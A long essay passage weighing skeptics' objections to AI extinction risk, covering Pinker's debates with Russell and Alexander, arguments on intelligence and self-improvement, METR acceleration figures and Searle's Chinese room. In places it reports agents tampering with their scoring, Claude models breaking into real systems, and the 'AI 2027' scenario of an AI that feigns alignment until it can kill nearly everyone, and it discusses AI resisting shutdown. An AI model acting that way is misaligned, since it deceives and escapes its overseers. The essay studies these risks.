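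The phone and the bee are counterexamples to the claim that every complex system protects itself, but Omohundro and Bostrom made a narrower claim about capable systems that choose their actions by looking ahead to the results, which a phone doesn't do. The bee fits Bostrom's account, in which survival is only a means to an end. A bee has no reason to avoid a death that serves the colony, just as a robot would have no reason to avoid destruction if that would deliver the coffee. The trouble arises in the many cases where staying switched on helps a system achieve its goal.

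Russell did not say any of this. He cited Omohundro's work on why optimizers seek resources, then moved on without rebutting the argument about the bee.

### One goal or many

The longest argument was about the second kind of scenario, in which, for example, a machine gives people tumours to study cancer. Pinker objected that the machines in these scenarios have only one goal, while even the stupid artifacts people already own are built to serve several. A car's designers want it to get from A to B, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

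Russell called the number of goals a "complete red herring". A system with several goals must be able to weigh them against one another, which gives it a single ranking of possible futures from best to worst. What matters is whether that ranking matches what people want, and he argued that it won't, because people always leave things out when they list what they care about. Nobody includes the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, but a lot of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

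He added that an optimizer doesn't simply neglect whatever is missing from its list. It typically pushes those things to an extreme, because doing so lets it do a little better on everything else. An invented example shows why. A system has 100 units of water to share out and two goals:

- The town's first 40 units are worth 5 points each, and any more are worth nothing.
- Water for crops is worth 1 point a unit.

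People would also value the first 30 units left in the river at 4 points each, but nobody has told the system. It gives 40 units to the town and 60 to the crops, for a score of 260, and leaves the river dry. By people's values, the best division is 40 for the town, 30 for the river and 30 for the crops, which is worth 350. The system would score that division at only 230 and reject it, so having two goals instead of one didn't protect the river.

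Pinker replied that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and that more exotic warnings concern risks that may be infinitesimal. His reply doesn't address the point about rankings. Russell invited him to write out the correct objective for a superintelligent system in his next paper so that others could look for ways it would fail, but Pinker didn't accept.

Russell's argument also has a gap. In the example, somebody would notice the dry river and add it to the list. The omission becomes a catastrophe only if the damage is irreversible or the system prevents the change, so the argument about objectives needs steps 3 and 4 to reach step 5. Developers train today's systems with graders that score behaviour, not with a written list of goals, but a grader can leave things out too. The agents that tampered with their scoring in July 2026 exploited a measure that failed to capture what OpenAI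 wanted.

### Bridges, chips and Facebook

Pinker argued mainly that ordinary engineering practice already includes safety. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is just what building bridges means. Likewise, he said, AI that avoids idiotic side effects is just AI. He also repeated his earlier point that nobody would give an untested system control of the world's infrastructure.

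Russell thought this far too optimistic about testing. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples, he said, and still missed a bug that caused arithmetic errors. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a circuit is correct, would have caught it. But such a proof covers only what happens inside the machine. To be confident about a powerful AI system, developers would need to know how the system and the world would change together, including every way the system might use the world to reach its objective.

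Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody. People react unpredictably, and a system can learn about physical reality only as fast as experiments allow. This is one of his better points, and it counts against stories in which a machine's plans all work flawlessly. It is weaker against the general argument, because a safety engineer has to rule out every dangerous plan, while a system needs only one to succeed to cause a disaster. Russell agreed that some ideas in the field were physically impossible but denied that this ruled out a system with serious global consequences.

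Russell drew his evidence from human institutions. He borrowed the inventor Danny Hillis's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to a machine that maximizes profit without regard for other human concerns and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That explanation accounts for the facts, but it also describes an objective that leaves out an important harm.

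Russell's other, more telling example came from a conversation with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. LeCun told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system worldwide with an incorrect objective. Russell asked about optimizing for clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it was the incorrect objective. This shows that a company full of capable engineers can make the mistake Pinker thought nobody would make. It also supports Pinker a little, since Facebook noticed the mistake and changed course, and the software did nothing to prevent that. Russell told the story in his closing statement, which came after Pinker's, so Pinker never replied.

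Pinker and Russell also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker argued that public fear after Chernobyl had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, and that fear of AI could deprive it of AI's benefits. Russell argued that the nuclear industry had lost those benefits because it paid too little attention to the risks beforehand. The two accounts are compatible, because people can overreact to an accident that better engineering would have prevented.

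Pinker's last worry was about priorities. Some people argue that because extinction would be almost infinitely bad, even a minuscule chance of it deserves attention. Pinker replied that the same reasoning would justify precautions against toxic killer gerbils, and that clever people should work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Russell asked whether Pinker would say the same if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. That is a good answer to the charge that the risk is merely conceivable, but it doesn't settle how much effort AI should get compared with pandemics, which Russell never specified.

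Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by either a solution or strict limits on development, but only if people discussed the ways such systems could fail, as nuclear engineers do. He proposed building AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore behaves more cautiously, though he himself noted that such a system might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers and that an optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but he still thought nobody would give one any power.

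### The letters of autumn 2026

Alexander and Pinker had disagreed about AI before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalled email discussions in which he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of the language model GPT-3, and Pinker by its blunders. The quarrel became public in September 2026, during a wider row over a former Anthropic employee who had warned that humanity might not survive five more years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026).

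On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, anywhere and at any time. He wrote that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in the online magazine Quillette. He said that debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward put-downs, and that their results depend on who buys a ticket. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and had not found it edifying. He shared Alexander's liking for bets to test beliefs, but thought people should bet on checkable predictions, not on who sways an audience.

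Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it had never been the purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage. He then took Pinker's arguments in order, starting with the objection that intelligence is not a quantity that can simply be turned up. He answered that he needed only the common-sense claim that models get more intelligent with each generation and will at some point pass humans.

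Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. Four days later he discussed the subject on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

Pinker and Alexander quarreled partly about whether Pinker had attacked people or ideas. Alexander accused him of saying, or helping others to say, that AI safety proponents are afraid only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker apologized for any inadvertent offence, but said that he had never publicly criticized Alexander, let alone called him names, and that calling a scenario preposterous is not an attack on the person who believes it.

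That distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the charge. Alexander had complained about Pinker's treatment of a group, including the posts he had passed on, and Pinker's denial was only about Alexander himself. Pinker was plainly writing about the group when, in a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused the people worried about AI of sharing "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The habit was reasoning through a long chain of dubious assumptions, which is fair to criticize, but the remark about membership added only an association. Alexander was hardly more restrained, since he announced that he would impugn Pinker's honour and then did so.

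### One in five or one in three

In his November essay, Pinker noted that Alexander had once put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five and another time at one in three. He dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", according to Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire that reviews the two men's letters in the novelist's voice.

The phrase is closer to the truth than AI safety proponents might like, since Carlsmith admitted that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, as an insurer can. In the podcast with Russell, Pinker had also cited research showing that even the best forecasters do about as well as chance when predicting more than five years ahead. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford began his answer to whether the robots will kill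 us all with "Hard to say", and he also mocked the habit of making up a number instead.

But "hard to say" does not mean "very unlikely". Pinker was also estimating a probability when he told Russell that the risks might be infinitesimal, and his estimate is no easier to check than Alexander's. It matters a great deal whose estimate is closer to the truth. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths, so the case for making it a priority has to count the people who would have lived in the far future. A one-in-five chance amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths among people alive now. The killer gerbils argument applies only to the first calculation.

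Alexander's figure is not unusual. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Many people who know the technology therefore share his concern, though the survey doesn't show that they can forecast its effects on the world.

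### Pinker's use of "AI 2027"

Pinker opened the November essay with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way.

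Quoting this was fair, since Alexander put his name to it and thinks extinction is a real possibility. Pinker was less fair about the dates. He wrote that Alexander had given no date for extinction, but that the authors considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year. The passage he had just quoted puts the killing in 2030, so 2027 can't be their most likely year for extinction.

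The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event happens later, and the median is 2030. Pinker did mention that the authors' medians were later.

A story this detailed is bound to be less likely than the general claim it illustrates, so making the story look absurd does little to weaken that claim. The scenario also describes a system that passes its tests because it is waiting, a case that Pinker's faith in testing doesn't cover.

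### Safeguards and the steps still in dispute

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins thinks both believe that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. According to her, Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned, so his opposition to a ban seems conditional.

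Liability suits the accidents that Pinker expects, because a company that must pay for small failures has a reason to prevent them, and preventing them may also prevent some large ones. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows, because no company can pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Limits on computing power apply before any harm occurs, but they restrict harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

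Step 1 remains in dispute because Pinker doesn't accept Alexander's picture of intelligence. On step 2, Robbins reports that Alexander thinks a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, by generalizing wrongly or finding shortcuts to reward. On step 3, the description of Shermer's episode still included the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Russell had disowned that version of the argument six years earlier.

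The disagreement over steps 4 and 5 is more concrete. Robbins reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-produced chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, and that Alexander expects people to hand over control. AI does currently rely on people, which gives even a hostile system a strong reason not to kill those who keep it running. In "AI 2027", the system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks. The protection Pinker describes therefore lasts only as long as AI needs people to supply its chips and power.

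## The objection that intelligence has no single scale or soon meets limits

Pinker's disagreement with Alexander over the meaning of "intelligence" is part of a wider dispute about step 1, capability. Kelly and Pinker argued that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could overtake humans. Chiang and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that AI systems would not improve themselves in a runaway loop. Pinker and the political writer Richard Hanania argued that even a very capable machine would fail to solve many problems, because they are too hard for anyone or require experiments as well as thought.

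One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, a machine might surpass humans without a runaway loop of self-improvement, or it might improve itself quickly and still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

### Kelly's squirrel and Pinker's gadgets

Kelly made his case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which first appeared in 2017 and is on The Technium. He complained that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. Such a line makes it easy to imagine a machine further along. Kelly thought no such line exists, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that AI would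 bring many new kinds of mind that are different from human minds but not superior to them.

He also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialized machine. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Pinker reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in an essay that Aaronson published on his blog, in the post *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, or smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and predicted no superintelligence,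 "just better and better gadgets".

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a statistic called *g*, or general intelligence. Pinker has long defended *g*, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it should stop making sense just above the cleverest human. He answered in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022) that *g* measures differences among people and has nothing to do with AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a supervehicle by extrapolating it. He added that simple programs from the 1970s could already beat people at several parts of an IQ test, though none could drive a car or cure cancer.

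That last point is strong. A test made for humans can be a poor measure of a machine, because the machine may pass it in a way that doesn't carry over to anything else. But Pinker's basketball example is weaker. Andrew Gauthier, one of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that the same player can work out a good strategy under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and translate a sentence. Step 1 is about systems with that sort of flexibility, which don't have to be optimal in every possible environment.

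### What "smarter than humans" has to mean

In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and eight colleagues wrote *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody arguing that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that size has many dimensions, such as height, weight and volume, so "larger than a human" has no clear meaning. Yet freight trains are larger than humans, because they exceed us on every reasonable measure. The parody shows that things with many dimensions can still be compared, but not that a machine will exceed humans on every dimension of intelligence, which is much harder to measure than weight.

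A machine may not need to surpass humans in every kind of intelligence. The squirrel in Kelly's example remembers acorns better than any human, but this doesn't protect it when people decide to clear the wood. Only the abilities that decide the outcome matter, and Carlsmith's version of step 1 mentions only those. Kelly's point about trade-offs is also weaker when a general system can use specialized tools. A person with a calculator can do arithmetic well without having a brain specialized for it, and today's language models also use calculators and search engines.

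The philosopher David Chalmers had addressed the problem of definition in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He thought the argument for an intelligence explosion did not need a single quantity called intelligence, only some capacity with two properties. Systems with more of it must be correspondingly better at creating systems with still more of it, and increases in it must go along with increases in other abilities that matter. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate for the first property, but it has the second only if systems that are better at AI research are also better at, say, strategy or persuasion. Chalmers acknowledged that this correlation might fail, so his analysis lets researchers test Kelly's objection.

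Aaronson tried to avoid definitions. He asked Pinker to imagine a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to talk to one another, and suggested that most people would call such a group superintelligent.

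Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker didn't think a machine that could produce such pronouncements in seconds would be superintelligent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better objection, that speed doesn't turn an ordinary mind into a great one. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both atoms and evolution, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have found. But both objections are about how much the simulation would achieve, so they don't refute Aaronson's main point that people could recognize something as superintelligent without having a definition of it.

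By July 2022 Pinker was saying that he didn't consider the word "superintelligence" meaningless. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could recognize but nobody will ever encounter. Aaronson noticed that this was a different claim. If superintelligence is conceivable but physically impossible, something must make it impossible, and the limits on human brains don't look fundamental. Unlike a data centre, a brain has to fit through the birth canal at birth, be carried and fed by a body, and evolve without any selection for skill at algebraic number theory.

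Kelly suggested that human intelligence might already be at the maximum, since every physical quantity known to science is finite. That doesn't follow, because a limit can be finite and still very far away. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 30 million times a sprinter's speed.

### Alexander's argument from one model to the next

In his October 2026 letter, Alexander claimed that models get more intelligent with each generation and will at some point pass humans. To support this, he reminded Pinker of their 2022 argument. Marcus had shown that GPT-3 failed at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker doubted it because he thought more training data could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

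Steady improvement alone doesn't establish Alexander's conclusion, because a series such as ½, ¾, ⅞ can rise forever without reaching 1. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for putting the ceiling just below human ability. Together with Aaronson's point about brains, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims such a ceiling exists.

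He also challenged Kelly's claim about animals, though without naming Kelly. According to Alexander, studies of rats, primates and birds have found a general factor of cognition, and some of this research compares species. If so, a chimpanzee is smarter than a mouse, even though the mouse may be better at some things. But one of the papers he links, by Evan MacLean and colleagues, tested 36 species on two tasks that measure self-control, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Finding a general factor among animals with related brains also doesn't show that neural networks have one.

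### Whether one factor explains language models' scores

Language models take many of the same tests, so researchers can check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 12 tests and found that a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75%, using 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% with 19 models and five tests. In humans the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

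Pinker remarked that a statistician can always extract one factor from a set of correlated scores. That is true, but the factor doesn't have to be large. If five abilities were unrelated, the biggest factor would account for only about 20% of the variation, or slightly more by chance.

A more serious problem is that the models come from different years. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both grow with age, though neither causes the other. Similarly, later language models are better than early ones at most things, so their scores would correlate even if each skill improved for a separate reason. Ilić and Gignac also suggested that the factor might reflect achievement, like that of a student who has studied for every exam, rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

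These doubts help Pinker more than Kelly, because they leave open whether a single mechanism explains the scores, and Pinker says none does. But if developers are improving everything at once, for whatever reasons, overall capability is still rising, and step 1 doesn't depend on why.

The pattern may also be weakening. When Krakauer divided the models by period, the general factor's share on four tests fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The last group had only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. One pair of tests, of coding and of difficult general knowledge, showed almost no correlation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis that found related but clearly distinct factors for comprehension,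 reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

Kelly was therefore right that a single number leaves out a lot. But his stronger claim, that comparisons between minds mean nothing, is inconsistent with how closely these scores rise together.

### Allen's brake and Chiang's compiler

In 2011 Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" for MIT Technology Review in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI to transform the world by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. Faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three would take too long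 because of what he called the complexity brake, the tendency of each discovery about the mind to reveal a more complicated level beneath it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that he and Greaves made a comparison with birds, whose flight an engineer can't simulate from their anatomy alone.

AI Impacts replied that Allen had given no measurements. Without them, his claim that progress is slow and there is far to go doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date. A bigger problem for his argument is that developers got capable systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first understanding human or artificial intelligence. The complexity that Allen gave as a reason to expect no powerful AI by 2045 is still there. It now makes it harder to learn what goals a trained network has, and therefore harder to make powerful AI safe.

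Chiang's "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter," published in The New Yorker in 2021, directly attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion. He found the idea less plausible the more he examined its assumptions, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang argued that being able to improve yourself once doesn't mean you can keep doing it. One of his examples was the compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that produces fast programs can translate its own code, which makes the compiler itself faster, but doing this again achieves nothing because the result is the same program.

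He accepted that recursive improvement happens, but only across a whole civilization, as people build on one another's tools and ideas. De Vries mostly agreed with him about this in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay.

The compiler stops improving because it applies the same rules every time, whereas AI researchers look for better methods. The point about civilization applies only to the version of the intelligence explosion in which a lone machine rewrites its own code. An AI company already resembles a small part of a civilization, with thousands of people, large stocks of data and chips, and now many AI agents that write code and run experiments, so a feedback loop can pass through the whole organization.

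Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly the returns shrink. Suppose the first round of research makes AI systems 10% better at research, and each later round adds half as much as the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on). The total gain will never exceed about 21%. If every round instead adds 10%, the systems are more than ten times as good after 25 rounds. Chiang and Allen in effect predicted something like the first pattern, while AI safety proponents who expect an explosion predict the second or something faster.

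Diminishing returns of some kind clearly exist. In a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that making a model ten times bigger usually makes it only somewhat better. The cost of training also grew roughly with the square of a model's size, so a model 100 times bigger cost 10,000 times as much. He therefore expected size alone to bring gradual progress, and thought any abrupt jump would have to come from new ideas.

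### AI research is already speeding up

The best evidence about the loop so far comes from inside Anthropic. The evaluator METR examined internal data to see how much AI was helping the company build better AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast and reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns or other bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

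METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027", which some of them co-wrote. They now expect that sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

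So computers are helping to make their successors smarter, and the title of Chiang's essay now looks wrong. The finding doesn't settle the rest of his argument. Anthropic's models work alongside people and with large amounts of hardware, which is roughly the collective kind of improvement he accepted. Nobody knows whether one doubling of speed will lead to another. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

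### The arithmetic of hard problems

Pinker raised a different kind of limit in his reply to Aaronson. He wrote that a thousandfold increase in speed is of little use against problems that grow exponentially, and that the search for a correct scientific theory must be one of them.

Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, so each extra unit of size doubles the work. A computer that can do 2⁵⁰ steps in a day, about 1.1 quadrillion, can solve a problem of size 50 in a day. Ten more units of size multiply the work by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can only reach about size 60 in the same time. The table compares this with a problem in which the work grows more slowly, with the cube of *n*, and the original computer also manages size 50 in a day.

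| Speed of computer | Largest *n* in a day, if the work is 2ⁿ | Largest *n* in a day, if the work is *n*³ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 times faster | about 60 | 500 |
| 1 million times faster | about 70 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion times faster | about 80 | 50,000 |

Pinker is right about problems in the middle column, but the extra speed can still decide a contest. Suppose two rivals need to solve a problem of size 58, one with the original computer and the other with the computer that is a thousand times faster. The first needs 256 days and the second about six hours. The second wins easily, even though its absolute ability is only slightly greater, 60 instead of 50. Small advantages also add up over repeated encounters. A player who wins 60% of individual games will win a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time.

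People also rarely need a perfect solution. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to find the shortest route through a set of addresses grows exponentially with the number of addresses. But a delivery company with 1,000 addresses doesn't need the shortest route, and fast methods can find one that is only a few per cent longer. Human brains are subject to the same limits on computation, so people also rely on approximate solutions. Those limits didn't stop humans from becoming the dominant species, because humans only had to find better solutions than other animals did.

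The limit matters most where an approximate answer is useless. For example, a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt a message protected by a well-designed cipher, so even a much more intelligent system couldn't break some ciphers by trying every key.

Better methods can achieve what speed can't. If someone finds a way to solve the problem in 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps, the original computer can handle size 100 in a day. The old method would need a computer a quadrillion times faster to do that. Pinker himself wrote that progress depends on the quality of an intelligence and not only on its speed. He is therefore objecting to speed as a substitute for intelligence, which gives no reason to think that greater intelligence would be useless. Aaronson accused him of a "switcheroo", because the imaginary Einstein was as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before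 anyone sped him up.

### Hanania on problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania made the most general case for diminishing returns in his essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* in February 2023. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said he had low confidence in his argument. He thought most problems are either so easy that extra intelligence adds nothing, such as multiplying 5 by 5, or so hard that it barely helps, such as bringing democracy to China or predicting world GDP in 2250. He also thought people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of tasks, like writing a great novel, that some humans can do and others can't.

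Hanania thought taking over the world would be among the problems that are too hard. A program can master chess by playing against itself because the simulated game is identical to the real one. Nobody has a simulation of world politics that good, and a machine could only test one by intervening in the world it was trying to control. Hanania cited a claim by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that complexity grows exponentially with the number of parts in a system. He illustrated it with a party, where three guests form 3 pairs and six guests form 15. But the number of pairs grows much more slowly than that, roughly with the square of the number of guests. The number of possible groups of guests does grow exponentially, doubling with each arrival. A party of 60 has 1,770 pairs and over a quintillion possible groups.

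The problems Hanania cites are hard for a person thinking alone with today's tools. Nobody in 1800 could have reached the moon, however intelligent, but a series of inventions later made it possible, though still difficult. His objection is stronger for long-range prediction, where small errors multiply and a brilliant forecaster may do very little better than a good one.

His essay ends with a paperclip maximiser that understands all this, concludes that conquest is too uncertain, and settles for making its company more efficient. Bostrom had attached a similar condition to instrumental convergence, noting that an agent among strong rivals may lose by grabbing resources. This gives a weak system a reason to cooperate, but the reason no longer applies if the system becomes strong enough to expect to win.

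Hanania later said that readers' most important criticisms were of his assumption that a machine would have to gain power through ordinary politics. Killing people, or threatening to, might be much easier than controlling them. The Chinese Communist Party would be hard to manipulate, but a system that didn't need its cooperation wouldn't have to manipulate it.

The essay also led to an email discussion with Pinker, which Hanania published. That discussion and his talks with the economist Robin Hanson changed Hanania's views quite a bit. He suggested to Pinker that long fights over whether *g* is real had encouraged people to imagine intelligence as one scale running through animals, humans and machines. Pinker agreed that the fear of AI rests on the mistaken idea that enough intelligence would make a machine omniscient and omnipotent. This is a fair complaint about some stories of superintelligence,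 but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, in which AI systems need an advantage over people and can be ignorant of a great deal.

### Waiting for experiments

Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone drives progress "thinkism". He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything published about cells, because the necessary data don't exist yet. He added that living tissue grows at its own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Pinker agreed, and concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

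If half the time in a research project is spent thinking and half waiting for results, making the thinking a thousand times faster still leaves the project taking just over half as long. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, the project goes almost ten times as fast, and even faster thinking adds almost nothing. The need for data therefore limits the speed of progress, most severely in fields like medicine.

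One of Hanania's readers cited the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists designed within days and then tested for most of a year. The delay supports Kelly and Pinker, since no amount of intelligence could have shown that the vaccines were safe without trials in people. The example also shows the limits of their reassurance, because trials exist to protect patients, and a system that didn't care about people would have no reason to run them.

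A better thinker can also get more out of existing data. Mateus Araújo, who commented on Aaronson's post, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was available by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. On that view, physicists could have developed the theory decades earlier without a new instrument. AI experiments run on computers, so they are delayed mainly by the wait for chips and electricity, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow. This is why the speed-up at Anthropic could happen before anything similar in biology.

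### Fast but uneven progress

In 2017 Kelly asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, meaning that its power doubled at regular intervals. He had found none. His request was reasonable, and METR now publishes a measure that comes close to meeting it. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025.

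This measure is not a scale of intelligence either. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and a task that takes a person twice as long may not be twice as hard. But Kelly wrote in 2017 that only the resources going into AI, not its performance, were growing exponentially. He allowed that this could change, and performance on these tasks has since grown exponentially.

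Some of the skeptics' best current evidence comes from the same METR research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is much harder when a good answer is difficult to define or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

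This unevenness is the part of Kelly's objection that still holds. It could slow AI research if good judgment turns out to be the bottleneck, but it offers less protection against harm. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 were highly skilled at hacking but poor at judging whether their surroundings were real, and that poor judgment was part of what made them dangerous.

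## The objection that machines lack consciousness or understanding

A skeptic can accept that AI systems keep improving on tests and still deny that they think. Searle defended that position for decades, and in October 2014 he applied it to existential risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a New York Review of Books essay on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us were "not a real danger", because such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

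Taken at face value, this objection would defeat several steps of the alignment argument. A machine without intelligence would lack the capability that step 1 assumes, and one without motivation would have no goals to go wrong in step 2 and no reason to seek resources in step 3.

### The Chinese room and the pocket calculator

Searle's view of computers goes back to a thought experiment he published in 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shape, follows the rules and passes back correct answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does only what the man does,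 so Searle inferred that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

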